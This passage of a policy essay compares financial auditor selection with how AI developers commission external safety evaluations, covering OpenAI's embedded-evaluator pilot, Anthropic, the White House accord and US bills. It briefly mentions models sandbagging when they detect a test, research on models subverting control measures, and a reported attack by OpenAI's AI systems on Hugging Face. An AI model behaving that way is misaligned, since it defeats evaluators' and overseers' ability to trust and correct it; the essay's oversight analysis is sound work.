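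| Korean periodic designation | Regulator, for three years | Company | Regulator; the company regains its choice afterwards | Stops management from picking a lenient firm in those years | Higher fees, rigid matching |
| English local audit | PSAA | Audited body | PSAA | Keeps councils from rewarding or punishing auditors | Dependence on one buyer and a few firms |
| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, but the company can change insurers | Gives the chooser a stake in accurate accounts | Premiums, possible disputes over claims |

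An outsider's power to choose an auditor, like an audit committee's under Section 301, does little good without control over the fee and the scope of the work. For example, a designated auditor in Korea or an auditor chosen by an insurer would miss things if management could keep it out of a subsidiary. Legal auditing standards set a minimum for the work but leave a lot to judgment.

An auditor needs the approval of whoever controls its reappointment. Under Korea's periodic system, management can't reward a designated auditor during the three years, but audit firms know that companies will choose freely again afterwards and that a reputation for strictness may lose them business. An insurer or PSAA has more lasting influence, if it uses its power to keep careful auditors and drop careless ones. The Korean institute that assigned auditors before 1984 apparently didn't do this, and being independent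 of management didn't by itself give auditors a reason to do better.

### What outsiders know and want

The main practical objection is that outsiders know less about the company. An audit committee meets the auditor and sees how management answers questions, whereas a regulator with thousands of companies has to use simple rules. Korea originally matched companies with auditors by size, which could assign a bank to a firm that mostly audited manufacturers. The regulator has begun to give more weight to quality. A draft rule from July 2026 would let medium-sized audit firms with high quality scores audit some large companies that only the biggest firms may audit now, according to 성 (2026), in *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고*.

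Choosing an auditor poorly suited to the company is harmful, but an outsider can fix this problem by asking audit firms about their experience or letting the company reject one unsuitable candidate. Setting the audit's scope is a harder problem, because an outsider who doesn't know where the company's risks lie may have to ask management, which would give management back some of its influence over the audit.

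Outsiders also have their own interests. Ronen argues that regulators want the goodwill of the industries they oversee, partly because they may work there later, and that their budgets depend on politics. Some shareholders plan to sell soon and would profit from an inflated price. An insurer may dispute a valid claim. A government that appoints the examiner of a company it owns, or of an AI developer it relies on, may not want to hear bad news.

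An outside appointer's own interests matter less if they differ from management's. An insurer that wants to avoid claims may push for overly cautious accounts, but it has no reason to hide an inflated profit before it sells a policy. The danger is greater when the outsider wants the same result as management. Examples are a controlling shareholder or a regulator that would be embarrassed by a scandal.

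## When an AI developer commissions its own external evaluations

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, much as company managers once chose their auditors. In autumn 2026, several developers promised evaluators far more access, and six companies promised to hire outside auditors for their safety controls. These promises mainly cover what evaluators may see and who hears their findings. The companies have said much less about who picks the evaluator.

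### What evaluators examine

An external evaluation can cover a developer's models, its safety practices, or both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of work:

- In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a question such as how well a model can plan laboratory work or break into computer systems.
- In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's own tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, it trained versions of the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few outsiders had the computing power to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review the method and results.
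- In expert probing, specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and judge how much it would help a novice.

Evaluators of safety practices check, for example, whether a company monitors all the AI systems its own staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on such practices as on the model, and that some of the worst may arise inside the company long before a release.

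External AI evaluation differs from a financial audit in three ways that affect who should commission it. First, financial auditors work to established standards, while AI evaluators have few settled ones. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The developer and evaluator therefore have to negotiate much of what a standard would otherwise settle, which gives the developer more influence over the scope.

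Second, evaluators need access to things that developers guard closely. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some evaluators early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). This reasoning can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. An evaluator who can't see the reasoning might report in good faith that the model is harmless. A developer can therefore affect the findings by refusing access, without asking anyone to change a report.

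Third, evaluators often have little time. An auditor examines a financial year that has already ended, but until recently, according to Apollo Research, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. A serious finding at that point could delay the launch.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to an annual audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed whole companies rather than single models and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated at intervals, regardless of when models are released. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose.

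### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI invites its outside testers and offers to compensate all of them with money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation does not depend on the results. This removes the most direct pressure to report favorable findings, but testers who hope to be hired again may still want to please OpenAI, which decides whom to invite.

OpenAI also controls publication. The contract excerpts it released in 2025 require testers to get its written approval before they publish anything. Its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever testers discover by using those models. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing.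 One excerpt ends confidentiality for most information after two years, but by then a finding would probably concern an obsolete model.

The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests did persuade the company to change its method, and OpenAI published the recommendations it accepted along with its reasons for rejecting the others. This is good evidence that evaluators can influence a developer that hires them. But it is an easy case, because advice on improving a test is more welcome to a developer than a finding that would stop a release.

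### The embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The public had just learned details of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced a similar plan. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot of "embedded" assessments, in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce and the company Goodfire work inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring, and the alignment of its models (how far the models pursue the goals their developers intend).

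Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one of these agreements in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. The table compares these terms with those OpenAI described in 2025.

| | OpenAI's testing terms, 2025 | Transluce's pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
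| Who chooses the evaluator | OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce agree; OpenAI approves each staff member |
| Who sets the scope | Outside teams may use their own methods; OpenAI decides on access | The two negotiate; OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Who pays | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | OpenAI covers computing and workspace but pays no fee |
| Who receives the findings | OpenAI | OpenAI; its Safety and Security Committee gets the unredacted version |
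| Who controls publication | OpenAI must approve | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions |

The biggest improvement is that Transluce's complete findings will now go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were satisfactorily addressed. Transluce can also bring disputes about access or redactions to the committee, after first raising them with a contact at OpenAI.

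OpenAI commissions the evaluation, although the committee receives it. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will depend on the committee to act on those findings.

Transluce takes no fee, so the pilot is close to an arrangement in which the firm chooses its auditor but somebody else pays. Pensamiento and Valdés did not test that arrangement in their experiment on social audits, so their results can't show whether it is enough to keep an evaluator candid. An unpaid evaluator can still want something from the developer. Transluce, for example, needs OpenAI's consent to do the broader assessment that both intend for early 2027. They have not settled the details.

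The inequality for auditors applies here too, with access in place of fees. As an invented example, suppose working inside a developer helps a nonprofit evaluator raise $3 million in donations, and a harsh report would increase its chance of losing access by 30 percentage points. The report would then have an expected cost of $900,000, even though the developer has never paid the evaluator anything. Many people at such nonprofits joined because they worry about AI, which should make them harder to sway than the inequality implies. But losing access would also stop them from doing the work they care about, so even a sincere evaluator might soften a report to keep the access it needs for future ones.

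Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They want to find out whether models try to subvert the measures that keep the models or their successors under control. They will look for such attempts in training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and will check whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work.

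Those limits may be serious. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo Research had said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

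This last rule may well keep worried employees away, because it gives them no anonymous route like the one Section 301 requires for accounting complaints.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of evaluators, since OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce also says that its access is not "employee-like".

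The right to describe these limits is valuable because readers can then give the conclusions less weight. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its findings, but it can only list what it knew to request.

### Anthropic after its stock market listing

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

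In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. NPR reported that it raised concerns about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own. An evaluator that works with a developer's consent can therefore publish alarming findings. But it is unclear whether these findings were unwelcome to Anthropic, since a report that a company's AI greatly speeds up research may also impress investors.

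In 2023 Anthropic described an unusual way of electing its board. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a share of its directors that was due to grow to a majority. This should make some directors less dependent on the chief executive for their seats. But it gives the trustees at most indirect influence over the choice of evaluator, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

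Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so Rule 10A-3 now governs who hires its financial auditor. As a newly listed company, it has up to a year to make its audit committee fully independent. The rule does not cover METR, because METR is not an accounting firm.

Suppose that in the same week, Anthropic's auditor objects to how the company counts some revenue, and a safety evaluator objects that the company's monitoring misses some of the AI agents its staff use. The table shows what the rule requires in each case. Anthropic could give its evaluators more protection by contract.

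| | Financial auditor | Safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The audit committee | Management may |
| Who hears the objection | The audit committee, directly | Whoever the contract names |
| Who settles the dispute | The audit committee | Management may |
| Who can end the work | The audit committee | Management may |
| Who can complain anonymously | Employees, about accounting or auditing | The rule provides no route |

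Rule 10A-3 may create an exception, because it also covers attest work by the accounting firms it applies to. If Anthropic hired such a firm to attest to a statement about its safety controls, the audit committee would arguably have to make the appointment. Management could hire METR to examine the same controls, however dangerous the models were, because METR is not an accounting firm.

Directors could close most of this gap themselves by making the audit committee, or another independent committee, responsible for safety evaluations. If the audit committee took on that duty, it could probably use its existing power to hire advisers at the company's expense.

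### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is apparently the document that Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four layers of control:

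1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

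This resembles the system for financial reporting, with its internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditor and audit committee. The main difference is that the accord, as Mascellino describes it, has the committee receive the auditor's report but, unlike Section 301, doesn't specify who inside the company hires the auditor. Management could therefore keep the power that the Act took from it in financial audits.

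The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly. Londono considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought other questions about governing advanced AI remained open.

In December the companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

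A company can hire its auditor a month before the board committee has to meet, so at a company without an active committee, management will probably make the choice. The auditor may also have to agree to a scope before any standards exist to test against. A committee could renegotiate the terms in January, but the studies of auditor selection suggest that directors rarely undo a choice executives have already made.

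Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is testing, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the point is sound. The Act bans auditors from designing the financial systems they audit, and the accord has no such ban.

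### Rules for the evaluator

Evaluators have tried to write some of the missing rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR and SecureBio were among its early adopters, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

In September, the forum also published an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), asks that developers neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make a reward depend on the findings. Under its conditions, evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, full editorial control, and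 prompt, unfiltered communication with the board. Developers could request redactions only for a limited time and for limited reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Several signatories run evaluation organizations, so they stand to gain from more of this work, but they also know firsthand how developers can obstruct it.

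OpenAI's pilot doesn't meet these conditions on access, and its ban on publishing results about internal models goes beyond a time-limited redaction. Anthropic's use of Accenture is harder to judge. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially, and Accenture is far too large to depend on one client. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so Accenture may well fail the letter's test about other business.

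*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes of its own. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 is also lenient about family and friends, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The paper illustrates these loopholes with a deliberately absurd example. The co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also considered investing in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

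Some of these gaps resemble those in the Act's independence tests, which also don't cover friendship or past employment. They may matter more here because advanced AI is a small field where evaluators, developers and donors often know each other. A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Waiting periods and fuller disclosure seem more practical. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures.

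Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of future access. This is probably the most important objection, because even an evaluator with no financial ties needs the developer's permission to return, and no rule about the evaluator can solve that problem. AEF-1's requirements apply to the evaluator, whereas Section 301's apply to the people who hire the auditor.

### Why developers want to keep control

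Developers have serious reasons to limit outsiders' access. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator with a copy of a model that has no safeguards also poses a security risk that an auditor with a copy of a ledger does not. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff partly for this reason.

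Security justifies background checks, on-site work and some redactions, but not letting the team whose work is under review choose the evaluator, since a board committee could hire from a list of people the security staff has cleared. Security also isn't a good reason to keep findings from directors, who are already entitled to the company's secrets. OpenAI seems to accept this, as it agreed to give its committee the unredacted version of Transluce's findings.

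Speed is a better argument for leaving management in control. A committee that meets every few months can't approve each request for access in the weeks before a release. But much of the time pressure comes from testing only just before release. If evaluators work inside a company all year, or assess it at fixed intervals as METR does, the committee can choose them well before anyone knows what they will find.

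Developers also want time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. This delay is reasonable when a report would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. It is harder to defend when the finding is that a company's oversight is poor, because that doesn't help attackers and the public may need to know it before the next release. A fixed deadline would prevent most abuse of the delay if the developer couldn't extend it alone.

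### Who inside the company should commission

Within an AI developer, the main options for who hires the external evaluator are the team that builds the model, an internal audit function that reports to the board, and a committee of the board.

The team that builds a model usually has the most expertise. It knows where the model is weak, can give evaluators the right version early, and can act on their findings the same day. The gpt-oss review shows how useful this can be. However, the team also wants to release the model, so it is like a CFO choosing who checks the accounts. It should be free to hire as many outside testers as it likes to improve its work, but their favorable reports are only weak evidence that the model is safe.

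Schuett (2023) argues in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* that leading AI developers should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and employees could bring their concerns to it. Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits, that the work would slow things down, and that much depends on whether executives and directors cooperate.

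An internal audit team could do much of the work a committee lacks time for. It could draft the evaluation's scope, compare evaluators, and notice when a colleague refuses access without good reason. The team would need machine learning experts, whom an ordinary internal audit department doesn't have. But the second layer of the accord requires companies to build a team with similar skills anyway.

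The independence of internal auditors is more doubtful. They depend on the company for their salaries and careers, and at an AI developer they may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Rule 10A-3 doesn't cover them, so at many companies the law leaves management free to hire and dismiss the head of internal audit. If management does so, letting internal audit choose the evaluator would change little. A board committee would have to control the hiring, dismissal and pay of the head of internal audit.

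A board committee is formally the most independent of the three, and it can stop management from dismissing an evaluator for a harsh report. Its weakness is limited expertise. *Inexpert Supervision* found that boards without experts struggle to oversee cybersecurity, and AI safety is at least as technical. OpenAI's committee is better placed than most, since its chair in 2024, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, but one expert who meets management occasionally can't follow every test.

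The research on audit committees also suggests that formal authority would often give a committee little influence. Only an AI developer's staff can judge which evaluator understands the models, so executives could easily end up making the choice, as they usually did at the large Dutch companies.

For this reason, I expect a committee to do better if it actually makes a few decisions than if it is responsible for all of them. Internal audit could run the search and the daily work, while the committee decides which evaluators to appoint, whether to invite them back, and what to do when management refuses them access. These decisions most affect whether an evaluator can safely be candid, and directors can make them without understanding every test. The committee should also meet evaluators without management present. At OpenAI this would be a fairly small change, because the Safety and Security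 Committee already receives findings and hears disputes.

However, no change inside the company can fully prevent shareholders' interests from conflicting with the purpose of an evaluation. An audit committee represents shareholders, who lose money when the accounts are false, so its interests largely match the purpose of the audit. But shareholders in an AI developer may gain from an early release while much of the risk falls on other people, so a committee that serves them faithfully could still prefer a narrow evaluation. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust are meant to give directors wider aims than profit, but both companies still need investors' money to compete.

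## When governments or other outsiders commission evaluations of an AI developer

Even a board committee answers to investors, and many of the people an AI accident could hurt are neither investors nor customers. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that a company's own audits tend to neglect such people. For example, a developer of policing software naturally thinks about the officers who use it, and may overlook residents of the neighborhoods they patrol. If nobody inside the company represents these people, someone outside may have to commission the evaluation for them.

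### How much of the harm shareholders bear

Shareholders already have good reasons to want careful evaluations, up to a point, because a company that causes a disaster may face lawsuits, lose customers and provoke new laws. An example with invented numbers can show where that point lies. A developer is worth $200 billion, and delaying a model for more tests would cost it $1 billion. The tests would remove a danger, and the company must pay for any harm it causes until its money runs out.

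| | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the tests | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | $150 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected harm to everyone | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss to shareholders | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Do shareholders gain from the delay? | Yes | No |

Shareholders would pay to prevent the accident because they would bear its full cost. They would not pay to prevent the catastrophe, though it is worse, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. A committee that served them faithfully might therefore order a thorough search for ordinary failures but only a cursory one for the worst.

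The example favors the reply by assuming that victims can prove who caused their losses, which they often can't. But it also leaves out that a catastrophe could harm shareholders personally and would damage other companies that many of them own. Stricter liability would bring shareholders' interests closer to the public's, but no law can make a company pay more than it has.

### What outsiders may lack

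The more practical reply is that outsiders may evaluate AI systems badly. Raji and colleagues describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. The software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The agency had access to the software and the skill to test it, but it did not check for these differences until outside researchers had.

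The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, points out that third-party audits and other requirements in the blueprint depend on methods that do not yet exist. A law can require an evaluation before anyone knows how to do it well, and whoever commissions it will then have to decide what counts as good enough.

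Access is also hard to arrange. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. One reason is that small changes can matter a great deal, such as a company switching off a safety feature after the test or an employee carrying out a copy of the model on a USB stick.

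These problems also affect evaluators whom the developer hires, but an outsider with legal powers can demand access that those evaluators have to negotiate.

### Who would choose, pay and receive

Proposals for outside evaluation mostly combine a few basic arrangements. The table shows how each would usually work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
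|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute tests models itself | Government | Taxpayers | Government, then the developer |
| A regulator assigns private evaluators | Regulator | Developer or a common fund | Regulator and developer |
| A regulator approves private evaluators | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Developer; the regulator gets what the law specifies |
| A common fund pays evaluators | Whoever runs the fund | All developers, through a levy | Whoever the fund's rules name |
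| An industry body sets standards | Developer, within the standards | Developer | Developer, unless the standards add others |

Raji and colleagues surveyed ten American systems of third-party audit, from organic food to nursing homes. In six of them, the audited company chose and paid a private auditor, and in the other four, public officials did the audits. None of the ten had a regulator assign private auditors, which South Korea does for company accounts and the Gujarat experiment did for pollution. Having a regulator assign auditors may work well, but American regulators have little experience of doing it.

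### What the EU and California require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that complies with the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not. The code makes an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. This is reasonable because there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives a developer that dislikes the available ones a reason to call them unqualified.

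Under the code, the developer normally chooses the evaluator. But the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, in which case the office appoints the experts instead of the developer. The office can use this power when it has doubts about a company or a model, so the power is a backup rather than a routine check.

Auditors can count as independent under such laws even if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Raji and colleagues note that this was true of the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

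California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) depends more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Section 407 likewise required companies to disclose whether they had a financial expert on the audit committee, not to have one. Companies soon named experts, partly by giving the title to directors they already had. A developer embarrassed to report no outside evaluation could similarly hire a friendly evaluator for a narrow test and truthfully report that it used one.

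### Government evaluators inside the company

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would test the models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would have no say in who evaluates them. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would narrow the gap between shareholders' interests and the public's.

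The bill's sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself". President Trump had said roughly the opposite in September, when six companies signed his voluntary accord. That same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had taken a position close to Jacobs's in a letter to Senate leaders, writing that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards.

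*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, offers some support for government testing. It compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, audits were expensive and the information was sensitive. They were heavily involved in auditing aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there is much more to audit and a mistake does less damage.

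Stein and colleagues concluded that advanced AI needs both public and private evaluators. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the tests that require access to a model's internal workings or that concern critical risks such as threats to national security. Private evaluators under public oversight could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that only require asking the model questions.

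This division seems sensible, but the comparison can't show that it works. Stein and colleagues recorded how governments have divided the work and acknowledge that they did not measure how effective the regimes were. Governments may have taken charge of aviation for historical reasons, and a system can last for decades without being the best available.

Staffing is the main practical problem. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of people for AI audits, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They based this on an American industry with $25 billion in revenue in 2024, so the number is probably higher now. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation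 (CAISI), had substantially less. CAISI would have to grow quickly while competing for staff with the companies it evaluates.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem, because AI advances fast. But a shorter deadline might place government evaluators in the companies who know less than the people they check. The delay is also less risky because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately.

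A government evaluator can also have the wrong incentives. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and the government wants American developers to stay ahead of China's. It also answers to American voters, while a catastrophe could hurt people anywhere. But an official doesn't lose a client by reporting a dangerous flaw.

### Private evaluators with a license

The other two bills rely on private "independent verification organizations" instead of government testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version of FRONTIER, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, also included independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan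 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains why lawmakers might prefer licensed private evaluators to a bigger CAISI. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so someone has to develop the science quickly and keep rebuilding it. The best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A guaranteed market would attract money and talent to the field.

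A guaranteed market would probably increase the number of evaluators, but their candor would depend on who chooses them. In parts of the United States, for example, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested but can choose among licensed private stations. Studies cited by Raji and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car, and that they favored lenient inspectors when they could choose. Licensing AI evaluators can keep out incompetent ones, but it doesn't stop a developer from looking for the most lenient of those who qualify.

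AI companies that pay for audits can have a lot of control over them. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and handled all public communication of the results. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask. Raji and colleagues therefore favor having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They add that when a company chooses the auditor, pays it and sets its scope and access, and little has to happen once the results are in, the audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself.

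Anthropic's draft bill would have left developers much of this control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

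OpenAI already pays its outside testers on that condition, but the condition doesn't remove their hope of future work or access, as Brundage and colleagues also point out. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

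In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies, and it would let the government block risky training. The October draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

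A regulator could prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators by assigning one from the licensed list, but it would need enough evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including government staff, worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many groups specialize, so a regulator that needed experts on biological weapons might find only one or two candidates. England's experience with council audits suggests that central appointment can go badly when there are too few firms.

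### Paying from a common fund

If a common fund paid evaluators, individual developers could not use fees to reward or punish them. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, insurers, and business customers in high-stakes fields.

Even a small levy could fund many evaluators. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1 percent of it, the fund would receive $100 million a year. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including computing (a made-up figure), this would support 200 people, a large addition to a field of a few hundred. A levy also spreads the cost fairly predictably, whereas a developer that pays for its own evaluation has a reason to keep it short.

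However, a fund solves only part of the problem. If developers still chose the evaluators, a lenient group could win more work even though the money came from the fund. The evaluators would also want to please whoever ran the fund. A fund run by developers would have one advantage over direct payment, because each company might be glad to see a rival's weaknesses exposed. But all the developers would benefit from evaluations that are cheap, quick and lenient.

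Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any one way of paying, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They called for urgent research and for progress toward new arrangements by the end of 2026. The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence for a central fund, though it also made other changes.

### Who sets the standards and checks the evaluators

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, it would have no government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

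Common standards could help evaluators even if developers wrote them. An evaluator could cite a rule when a developer wanted to narrow the scope of an evaluation, and readers could compare results across companies. Developers also know more than anyone else about how their models fail. But they would be setting the standards they are judged by, and would have good reason to leave out anything that none of them does well. Having a standards body also wouldn't determine who picks the evaluator.

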